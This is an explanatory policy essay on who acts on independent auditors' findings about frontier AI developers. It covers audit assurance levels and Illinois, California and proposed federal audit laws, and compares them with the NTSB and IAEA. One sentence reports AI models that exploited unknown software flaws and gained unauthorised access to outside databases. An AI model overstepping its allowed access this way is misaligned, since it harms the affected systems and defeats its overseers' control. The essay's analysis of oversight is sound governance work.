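# Who decides on accountability when independent auditors report on frontier AI developers

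## From finding to sanction: the work that has to be divided

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies publish safety frameworks, documents in which they promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and to restrict any model that has them. Outsiders cannot easily check these promises, because the test logs, unreleased models and records of release decisions stay inside the company. An independent auditor is an outside person or firm that gets access to this material, examines it against stated criteria and reports the result.

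After an auditor reports, another body still has to rule on whether the developer broke a duty, what it must fix and who pays, because the report itself doesn't punish anyone or repair anything.

### One skipped test, five acts

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before anyone uses it, including the company's own staff. An auditor reviewing the spring's release records finds no log of that test for one model. Engineers explain that they had tested an earlier version, considered the update minor and gave the new model to internal teams the same week. Five pieces of work must be done before this finding can lead to any consequence.

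Someone has to establish the fact. The auditor confirms that the log is missing rather than misfiled, speaks to the people who would have run the test, and writes that the company did not run it on this model before internal release. That statement is a finding, which assigns no blame and which the company can rebut only with evidence, such as the log.

Someone then has to judge the fact against a standard, for example by deciding whether an update counts as a "new model". An auditor who thinks it does will write that the developer failed to comply with its framework. This is a compliance opinion, an auditor's judgement that a developer did or did not meet a standard. It has no legal force by itself, and a second auditor might read the same clause differently. The judgement depends heavily on how the company worded its promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026),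 a proposal by researchers at more than twenty organisations, notes that current regulation contains few substantive safety standards and generally obliges companies only to have a policy of their own.

A determination is an authorized body's ruling on whether the developer broke a duty. The auditor's opinion leaves open whether the framework legally bound the company or only stated an intention and, if it was binding, whether the test of the earlier version excuses the omission. The ruling body has to answer both questions, and it has to hear the company first.

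Remediation means correcting what the audit found wrong. In this case the developer would run the test, keep staff off the model until the results are in, and change its release checklist so that it releases no model without a logged result. An auditor can recommend all of these steps, and Brundage and colleagues want recommendations in every report, but ordering them requires authority over the company.

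A sanction is a consequence that follows a determination, such as a fine, an order to stop, a dismissal or the loss of a licence. Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to pay or otherwise answer for harm or a breach of law. If the untested model had broken into another firm's network, that firm could sue for damages even if nobody fined the developer. A "deciding body" is whoever makes the determination or imposes the sanction.

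One body can perform several of these acts. A regulator with its own inspectors might perform all five. A company's board might too, if it sent staff to check the records, concluded that the head of research had broken the release policy, ordered the test and dismissed him. A court rules and issues orders, but it relies mostly on the parties for the facts. In American financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audit firms, inspects them and disciplines them. The independent auditor of an AI company normally stops at the finding and the opinion.

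Some acts may also never happen. The developer in the example might run the missing test the day after it sees the auditor's draft, and then nobody rules on anything. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give developers time to fix problems before publication. That is good for safety in this case, but less useful to anyone who wants to know whether the company keeps its promises when no auditor is there.

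### What an audit of a frontier developer examines

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as whether the company ran a test it promised, while evaluation includes judging whether that test was any good.

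People often use "audit" more narrowly to mean the evaluation of a model, in which an evaluator gives it tasks and measures what it can do or tends to do. If an evaluator had received the spring model in June, she might have truthfully reported that it was useless for cyberattacks without ever learning that the company had skipped its own test. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an older statement by Apollo Research, which does such work, treats the evaluation of AI systems as one of five kinds of audit. The others cover the design of training runs, decisions to deploy, security, and governance. In practice, auditors have focused heavily on models. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found comparatively little outside scrutiny of companies' risk management or safety culture.

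They want audits to cover the whole company because an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the overall risk, which they call an abstraction error. A developer runs many models at once, and some are internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who looked only at the flagship chatbot could have praised its controls and missed the skipped test, because the untested model was never released.

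An internal audit covers similar ground but is done by the company's own employees. They may have some independence from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not think it is enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Apollo Research gives one reason: internal auditors may go easy on colleagues to avoid a reputation for slowing them down. The same concern applies to outside evaluators who work inside a company, who get better information but may become less willing to report it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing such evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

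### How much weight a report can bear

Auditors differ in how much they see, and a deciding body needs to know how much before it relies on them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, queries it through its ordinary software interface, reads a limited set of documents and mostly trusts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the audit takes months or longer. The auditor samples testing logs, reads release checklists and decision records, interviews staff in several departments and repeats some of the company's tests. AAL-3 involves years of continuous oversight, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams, and is designed to work even if the company is actively trying to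 cheat.

Whether an auditor would discover the skipped test depends on the level of the audit. Suppose somebody had copied the earlier version's result into the release file. An AAL-1 auditor, who can spot an obvious omission in the documents but not a discrepancy between documents and practice, would probably accept the file. An AAL-2 auditor would catch the problem if this model were in the sample and nobody had forged the underlying log. An AAL-3 auditor reviews major release decisions as the company makes them, so the omission might surface within the week. Only an AAL-4 auditor works on the assumption that the log itself could be a careful fake.

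The two highest levels did not exist in practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year with investment, and guessed 2027 for the other two. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with heavy caveats, that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 engagement around $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

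These limits matter more to a deciding body when the audit report is favorable. A documented finding that the company skipped a test can support a ruling at any assurance level, provided the company has had a chance to produce the log. A clean report from an AAL-1 audit supports very little, because the auditor would have missed most of what could have gone wrong. When a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Such an inference may be fair, but it is weaker than a finding, and a body about to impose a fine should check which one it has.

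Companies also change their models, filters and tools so often that an accurate conclusion in a report can become misleading within days or weeks. This matters a great deal for remediation, where the body needs to know the model's current state, but less for the determination, since later updates don't change whether the developer ran the test before release.

### Why not let the auditor decide?

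It would be simpler if the person who found the skipped test also ruled on it. Most proposals separate the jobs anyway.

The usual reason for using private auditors is expertise. Governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand the newest models, and Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors can pay more and adapt faster. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in private auditing, but the hiring problem is real. Ruling on an auditor's findings requires different skills, namely reading statutes, weighing excuses and setting a penalty in proportion to the breach. Few people who can reproduce a cyberattack evaluation have been trained in these.

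The company's right to a fair hearing is another reason to divide the work. An auditor who has reported that the company broke its promise has a professional interest in being right. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft, put their objections on the record and take unresolved disputes to arbitration. These steps protect the accuracy of the report, but they do not give the company a judge with no prior position on whether "new model" includes an update. The company has a strong claim to such a judge once a large fine or an order to stop depends on the answer.

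A third argument for splitting the roles is that engineers may be more candid about the shortcuts they took if the auditor cannot fine their employer or get them fired. Something similar works in penetration testing, where a company hires outsiders to attack its systems and then works with them to fix the weaknesses, rather than treating the exercise as a single pass-or-fail examination. The argument is plausible, but the comparison does not settle it for frontier developers, who have far more to lose from disclosure than an ordinary client does. The argument is also weaker if the report goes straight to a prosecutor. Candour depends on how others may use the auditor's notes, and splitting the roles does not determine that by itself.

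The last reason is that penalties must be legitimate. The public can hold a regulator or a court to account for a fine or an order to withdraw a model in ways that it cannot with a private firm. An audit firm's claim to impose penalties is even weaker if the company under audit chose it and pays its fees. Brundage and colleagues therefore leave minimum standards and enforcement to governments and most of the examining to private auditors. They add that dividing the work keeps any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight.

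Separating the audit from the decision on sanctions causes delay, and the developer bears little of the resulting harm. Suppose the audit takes four months, the company has one month to respond and the deciding body needs three more. By then the untested model has been in use for most of a year, or the company has replaced it and an order to test it is pointless. A regulator with its own inspectors could have acted within a week of the discovery, but it might have mistaken a misfiled log for a missing test.

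Some of what the auditor learned is also lost, because the deciding body reads a report and does not hear the engineers explain themselves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors primarily need access to people. If he is right, the problem is worse for a board or judge who gets only the report, perhaps with passages blacked out. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects political and commercial interests to guide the redactions.

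The worst outcome is a finding that nobody acts on. The auditor reports a skipped test, the board notes the report, each body that could decide what to do assumes another is handling it, and the developer releases the next model the same way. Apollo Research concluded early on that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety. The auditor need not hold that authority, but whoever separates the roles has to name the body that acts next, which hardly anyone had to do until recently.

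### Why the question became practical in 2026

During the year, the risks grew less hypothetical and companies agreed to deadlines for auditing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, which includes promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance by January 31, 2027. The first reports will therefore arrive before anyone has settled what a rigorous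 audit is, let alone who rules on the findings.

Legislators have also acted, but unevenly. Illinois will have annual independent audits from 2028, while the federal audit proposals have not become law, as Tam notes in *United States*. California now regulates who may audit but does not require any developer to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On November 17, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that numerous states have already sued AI companies over harmful chatbot conversations, generally under ordinary consumer protection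 law.

That leaves five candidates for the skipped test:

- The developer's board can order the test and dismiss an executive within days, but it would be judging a company that it runs.
- The owners, meaning whoever holds or controls the voting power (shareholders, a controlling founder, a nonprofit parent or a trust), can replace a board that does nothing.
- A public regulator, such as the European Commission under the European Union's AI Act, can investigate and fine within the powers that a statute gives it.
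- An attorney general, a state's chief law officer, can investigate and sue, and usually needs a judge to agree.
- A court can bind everyone involved, once somebody brings it a case.

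## Who decides under the audit laws passed or proposed in the United States

In the United States, an auditor's report on a frontier developer generally leads to a ruling only if somebody sues. In Illinois, California and New York, enforcing the state's frontier AI law is mainly up to the attorney general, who has to persuade a judge that a developer broke it. The main federal bill would handle most breaches the same way, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model in an emergency before a court reviews the case.

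The three state laws overlap heavily. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate in all three states. That description is fair for safety frameworks and incident reports, but only Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act does not require audits, so an auditor's finding would surface there only if the developer had commissioned the audit for another reason. New York's attorney general can sue over breaches of the Act once it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

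### Illinois: a yearly audit and one official who can sue

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The act's main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 1, 2028, such a company must publish and follow a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

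The company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which must not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must show competence and experience by using people who know frontier model safety, but no state body approves auditors before they start work.

The auditor establishes the facts and gives an opinion on compliance. The report must state whether the company "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, it must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for carrying out the rules have real authority.

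This audit covers the framework and everything else in the same section of the Act: the transparency reports for new models, the summaries of internal risk sent to the state every three months, and the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor may therefore have to form a view on whether the company misled the public, a question lawyers usually argue before a judge. The required audit doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which come under other sections.

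The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is any good. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the company sets its danger thresholds, but it lets the company choose the thresholds. A developer that promises little can therefore get a clean report by keeping its promises.

The auditor's judgment affects what officials with legal power learn. Suppose the company in the earlier example skips the cyberattack test in the spring of 2028. The report need only describe *material* deviations, so an auditor who accepts the engineers' explanation that the update was minor might leave out the skipped test and conclude that the company substantially complied. The attorney general would then probably never hear of it.

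The Act sets a stricter standard for avoiding a penalty than for getting a clean report. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to comply with its own framework, and that clause does not include the word "substantially". The attorney general could therefore sue over a single skipped test even if the auditor had passed the company. The attorney general could also decline to sue after a damning report, because the Act does not require a suit.

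If the attorney general sues, a court decides the case, including whether the update counted as a new model. The Act excuses false statements the company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for violating the framework. The engineers' honest belief that the update was minor would therefore help more to reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation, than to defeat the claim.

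The penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one, which is small compared with the companies' revenue. It is unclear which violations count as subsequent. For example, an audit might uncover three skipped tests. The maximum penalty would be $7 million if the second and third counted as subsequent violations, but $3 million if a court treated all three as first violations because nobody had sued before.

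Only the attorney general can bring the case, and the Act creates no private right to sue over a violation. Customers and rivals therefore can't step in if the office is short of staff or the attorney general disagrees with the law. The advantage of this arrangement is that one office can develop a consistent view of what a framework promise means, and developers don't have to answer dozens of plaintiffs who read the same sentence differently.

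Nobody has clear authority to order the repair. The auditor recommends changes, but the company does not have to adopt them or reply, and the penalty clause provides only for money. The Act preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could look to those laws for grounds to seek a court order. A settlement seems more likely, because the company could promise to run the test and change its checklist in return for a smaller payment.

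Under the Act, the company must send a redacted copy of the audit report to the attorney general and to a single state agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, within 30 days of receiving it. Both offices must review the incident reports that developers submit, but the Act doesn't require them to review audit reports. It also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish or for anyone to respond. A report on the test skipped in the spring of 2028 might arrive in 2029 and go unread without anyone having broken the law.

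The agency can impose one kind of fine by itself, after notice and a hearing. From 2027, large developers must file a statement listing their addresses, major owners and contact people, and the agency can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it. The agency needs the attorney general and a court to act on other failures, such as a missing safety test.

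Access is another weak point. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The list of punishable acts does not mention refusing access, but it does include failing to have an audit performed as the Act requires, and an attorney general could argue that an audit without the required access does not qualify. Until a court agrees, an auditor who is refused access can do little beyond recording the refusal under methodology and declining to certify compliance.

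Illinois also lets the agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent if its requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are at least substantially as strict. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal rule then counts as complying with Illinois law to the extent that it meets that rule. If it falls short, it violates the Illinois Act too. But the penalty clause doesn't list this kind of violation, so the attorney general would have to treat the failure as one of the listed violations, such as not reporting an incident.

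### California: rules for auditors but no duty to hire one

Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, much as in Illinois. But SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the attorney general would have to learn of the skipped test from an employee, a journalist or the company itself.

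Two more bills, both concerning auditors, became law on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a designation, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria and application requirements by January 1, 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain their methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation that take account of conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

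The statute expressly does not require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Each year, a designated IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its own standards and methods, any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence, and any changes to its application. The report does not have to include what the IVO found at any developer.

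AB 1405 goes further by restricting who may do the work. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the bill's text as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would seem to fit, even if the developer ordered it voluntarily.

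Under AB 1405, the registered auditor delivers the report to the company it audited. The report must contain the results and the evidence for them, the limits of the audit, whether the company followed its own safety protocols and, where appropriate, measures to fix each deficiency. But the bill does not require the auditor to send the report to the attorney general, or the company to pass it on. If an auditor found the skipped test, the developer could run the test and keep the report to itself.

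The discipline in AB 1405 applies to the auditor. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removal, the auditor gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. If the auditor is a licensed accountant in good standing, the agency passes the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its usual procedures.

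There is a reasonable case for building this part first. Illinois will start requiring audits on January 1, 2028, the same day California's criteria for designating auditors are due, and developers will have to choose from a new market with few auditors. A California designation could help them, or the Illinois attorney general, tell good auditors from bad ones. But a voluntary system will tend to attract the developers with the least to hide, and even excellent auditors may not report any findings to the state.

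California's Executive Order N-9-26 set up an expert group that was due to report in November 2026. Such a group can recommend mandatory audits or a new body to make decisions, but the legislature would normally have to pass another law to make either binding on private companies.

### The FRONTIER Act: a second auditor with a harder question

The main federal proposal is the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a House bill known as the FRONTIER Act or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it, and the office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the text, dated July 22, 2026. It is not law, and if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. The bill sets out who does what in more detail than any of the state laws.

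The bill would create two systems of outside review, with separate thresholds. A large frontier developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would need an annual compliance audit, starting within a year of enactment. A very large frontier developer is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on development over the same period. It would also need continuing assessment by an IVO, which in this bill means a private organisation with a federal licence.

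The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, even in its wording on substantial compliance, material deviations and internal controls. It is narrower because the auditor checks the company only against the company's own framework, but the bill expressly gives the auditor access to personnel and systems as well as documents.

The IVO would have the harder job of assessing whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Test results cannot settle how much medical research, for example, would justify a given chance of such a disaster. A new Under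 Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs and approve their methods, which would give the government some influence over these judgements, but the IVO would make each one.

#### If the developer breaks its own framework

Under the federal bill, skipping the test would breach the duty to comply with the framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. The federal attorney general can sue for the penalty and for an injunction, so a judge could order the company to run the test. The Illinois Act has no clear power to order remediation.

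Under the daily rule, the maximum would be $60 million if the developer used the model for 60 days before testing it and a court considered the violation to have continued throughout. The developer would argue that the violation occurred only on the day it released the model. The bill does not settle this, but a framework's wording might. A promise not to *use* an untested model is easier to treat as broken on each day of use than a promise to test before release.

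State attorneys general can opt in to the federal system. They would then receive reports and could sue for the same penalties and injunctions, after notifying the federal government where feasible. The federal attorney general can intervene in a state's case. If the federal government sues first, states cannot sue the same company over the same violations while the federal case is pending. If a state sues first and the federal government follows, the state's case pauses and resumes only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding resolution on the merits.

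This improves on having a single possible plaintiff, since action on a finding would no longer depend on one office's interest in it. It doesn't fully protect against a federal government that wants to go easy on a developer, because a federal lawsuit that ends in a mild court-approved settlement might count as a binding resolution, and the states would then lose their claims over those violations.

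#### If the IVO says that the safeguards are too weak

The IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The IVO would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. By day 30, the developer would have to file a post-assessment report with the Under Secretary, including the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original assessment.

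The deadlines are shorter if circumstances change between reports. Once the IVO concludes that its earlier approval no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplemental report. The developer must respond within seven days of receiving it, and the Under Secretary must have that response and the IVO's new opinion within 21 days of the developer receiving the report. Unlike an annual audit, this process could keep up with a model that a company changes every few weeks.

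However, the bill does not penalize a developer for receiving an adverse opinion or ignoring the IVO's advice. It penalizes failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing the filings or misrepresenting facts in them. For example, an IVO might write that a model's protections against cyberattacks are inadequate and recommend restricting access. The developer could reply on time that it will study the matter. If the IVO called this response inadequate, the developer could file that opinion on time too. It would then have met its reporting duties without changing the model.

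The U.S. House of Representatives bill never plainly orders a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. An attorney general might still rely on its passing reference to "corrective action obligations", or on the rules the Under Secretary must write on the circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license", though the second phrase appears among the rules for the IVOs themselves. It would be safer to show that the weak safeguards also violated the company's own framework, or that the framework fell below the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary must set. Either would be grounds for the ordinary penalty.

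The Under Secretary can order a further assessment, for example to check whether the developer has made the recommended changes. That produces more evidence, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to find the safeguards inadequate and require better ones. The IVO can refer breaches of the assessment rules to the federal attorney general and the participating states. That would help if the developer had denied the IVO access, but not if it gave full access and then disagreed with the IVO's conclusion.

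The bill treats the IVO more severely than the developer in this situation. An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives the IVO a strong incentive to report problems. The bill does not fine a developer for ignoring the warning, though the developer faces bad publicity and perhaps trouble in a later lawsuit.

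The IVO is a private body, and its opinion rests on a contestable weighing of benefits against risks. One can defend this restraint on those grounds, but they are a reason to have a public official decide whether the opinion should lead to an order, which the bill does only for emergencies.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk at a very large developer would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and the power would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO.

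How often the Secretary could use this power depends on how "imminent" is read. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, a present *risk* is enough, even if nobody expects the catastrophe itself soon. On that reading, the Secretary could treat many adverse IVO opinions as emergencies. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant "imminent" to limit the power, and a judge might well agree. The skipped cyberattack test would be a poor case for either side, because without the test nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

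The Secretary would normally start by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a full written finding. The developer would first get notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time for these steps. The order would take effect when the developer receives it and expire after at most 45 days.

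The developer has 10 days to ask for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary may designate an officer to run the hearing. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

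A final order requires a written finding with the facts and reasons. It lasts for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts for each renewal. The order must state what would end it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. The company can apply to have it lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The order links a determination to a repair more directly than anything else in the bill, because the model stays restricted until the developer fixes the problem, the danger passes or the order expires.

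No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days without a judge examining the evidence. If the Secretary let the order lapse and never issued a final one, a judge might never examine the evidence. However, the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity without materially different facts.

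The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The judge decides whether the order was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This standard gives the Secretary considerable leeway, since the judge cannot overturn the order only because they would have weighed the evidence differently. Either side can appeal within 30 days.

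Violating an emergency order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 10 years. The federal attorney general has to bring the case, and the developer cannot use it to challenge the validity of a final order.

One official would find the facts, rule on them and impose the restriction, a combination of roles that the rest of the bill avoids. The bill combines them for speed, which is a good reason if a model is about to help someone attack a power grid. The time limits reduce the danger of misuse but don't remove it, because the Secretary is a political appointee who could order a halt just before a rival's product launch. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from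 improvised bans, but if the Secretary refuses to act, no other federal official can restrict a model on that ground.

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the Illinois Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A state might argue that obligations already in force are not "new", but the ban on *enforcing* such laws suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing ones. In that case, the Illinois provision on equivalent federal rules would have little effect.

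California's SB 813 and AB 1405 have a better chance of surviving because they regulate auditors rather than developers. States would also keep laws of general application, most rules on how other businesses use AI, and protections for children.

Under the bill, a state attorney general could no longer enforce the state's own frontier AI statute but could sue under a federal one, seeking daily penalties and injunctions. The federal statute would also provide for reports from IVOs, which no state law requires. The attorney general would have to stand aside whenever the federal government decided to bring the case itself.

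The table shows how each system handles the five acts. "Empty" means the law assigns that act to nobody. New York is omitted because its law gives auditors no role.

| System | Finding | Compliance opinion | Determination | Remediation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer | Same auditor | Court, if the state attorney general sues | **Empty**: the auditor only recommends | Court: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
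| California SB 53, with SB 813 and AB 1405 | **Empty**, unless the developer volunteers for an audit | **Empty**, unless the developer volunteers | Court, if the state attorney general sues under SB 53 | **Empty**: a voluntary auditor only suggests measures | Court: up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): developer breaks its framework | Auditor hired by the developer | Same auditor | Court, if the federal or a participating state attorney general sues | Court, by injunction | Court: up to $1 million per violation per day |
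| FRONTIER Act (bill): IVO finds safeguards inadequate | IVO | IVO | **Empty**, unless another breach or an emergency exists | **Empty**: the IVO recommends and judges the response | **Empty** for ignoring the advice |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, sometimes after an IVO referral | IVO, if it made the referral | Secretary, with court review after a final order | Secretary describes the fix and lifts the order | Secretary halts or restricts the model; court fines violators up to $10 million a day |

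## Setting how far the auditor's role should reach

An auditor in Illinois can report that a developer failed to comply with its framework, but the report has no consequences unless the attorney general sues. Lawmakers could have given the auditor a smaller role or a much larger one, and other sectors have tried both.

In the narrowest role, the auditor reports facts and makes recommendations. It would report that the developer never ran the cyberattack test, explain how the model passed the release checklist anyway, and suggest a better checklist, but would leave it to others to say whether anyone broke a promise. In a wider role, the auditor passes the facts to a named body with the power to rule on them. In the widest role, the auditor issues a certificate with legal effect. Without it, the developer could not release the model, or would lose some protection in court.

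### Facts and recommendations only

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline, ground an aircraft or write a rule. Those powers belong to the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

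Congress created the board in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and cut those ties by law in 1974. Crash investigators often have to ask whether the regulator approved a bad design, and they may be reluctant to do so if they answer to the same department. An AI auditor would need similar freedom to report that a regulator had accepted a weak safety framework.

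The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA can take part in an NTSB investigation because their engineers know the aircraft best. They may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives, and the board alone decides the probable cause. Federal law also bars anyone from using the board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages from the accident. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports, which leave out the analysis and the probable cause. A similar rule for AI would keep an auditor's theory of why a company skipped a test out of a damages suit, but would let a judge see that no log of the test existed.

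The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to each recommendation that the board sends to the department. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. The duty does not cover the airlines, manufacturers and state governments that also receive recommendations. Illinois does not impose even this modest duty on AI developers.

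The NTSB says it has issued more than 15,000 recommendations and that recipients have adopted over 80% of them. That is impressive for a body that can't compel anyone, but the board itself judges which responses are acceptable, and it may avoid recommending things that nobody would do. The adoption rate also doesn't show how long recipients took to act. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board recommended automatic controls that stop a train when its crew fails to. Congress required them on many main lines only in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

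An AI auditor with the same powers would probably get fewer than 80% of its recommendations adopted. Plane crashes are public and frighten customers, and the FAA can turn a recommendation into a binding rule. But a skipped AI test may harm nobody, at least at first, and the developer may have replaced the model before it responds to the auditor's report.

In June 2026, the federal government cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, its most capable public model, days after launch. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Anthropic disputed that the technique at issue was dangerous and pointed out that rival models could do the same, while the government showed almost none of its evidence. An independent investigator could have provided useful neutral facts by testing the rival models and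 publishing the results, but somebody with public authority would still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

### Facts for a body that rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure material, take samples and review camera footage. Under the agency's statute, they report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board is made up of 35 member states, and the inspectors have no vote on it. It can call on the state to correct the problem, and it reports non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

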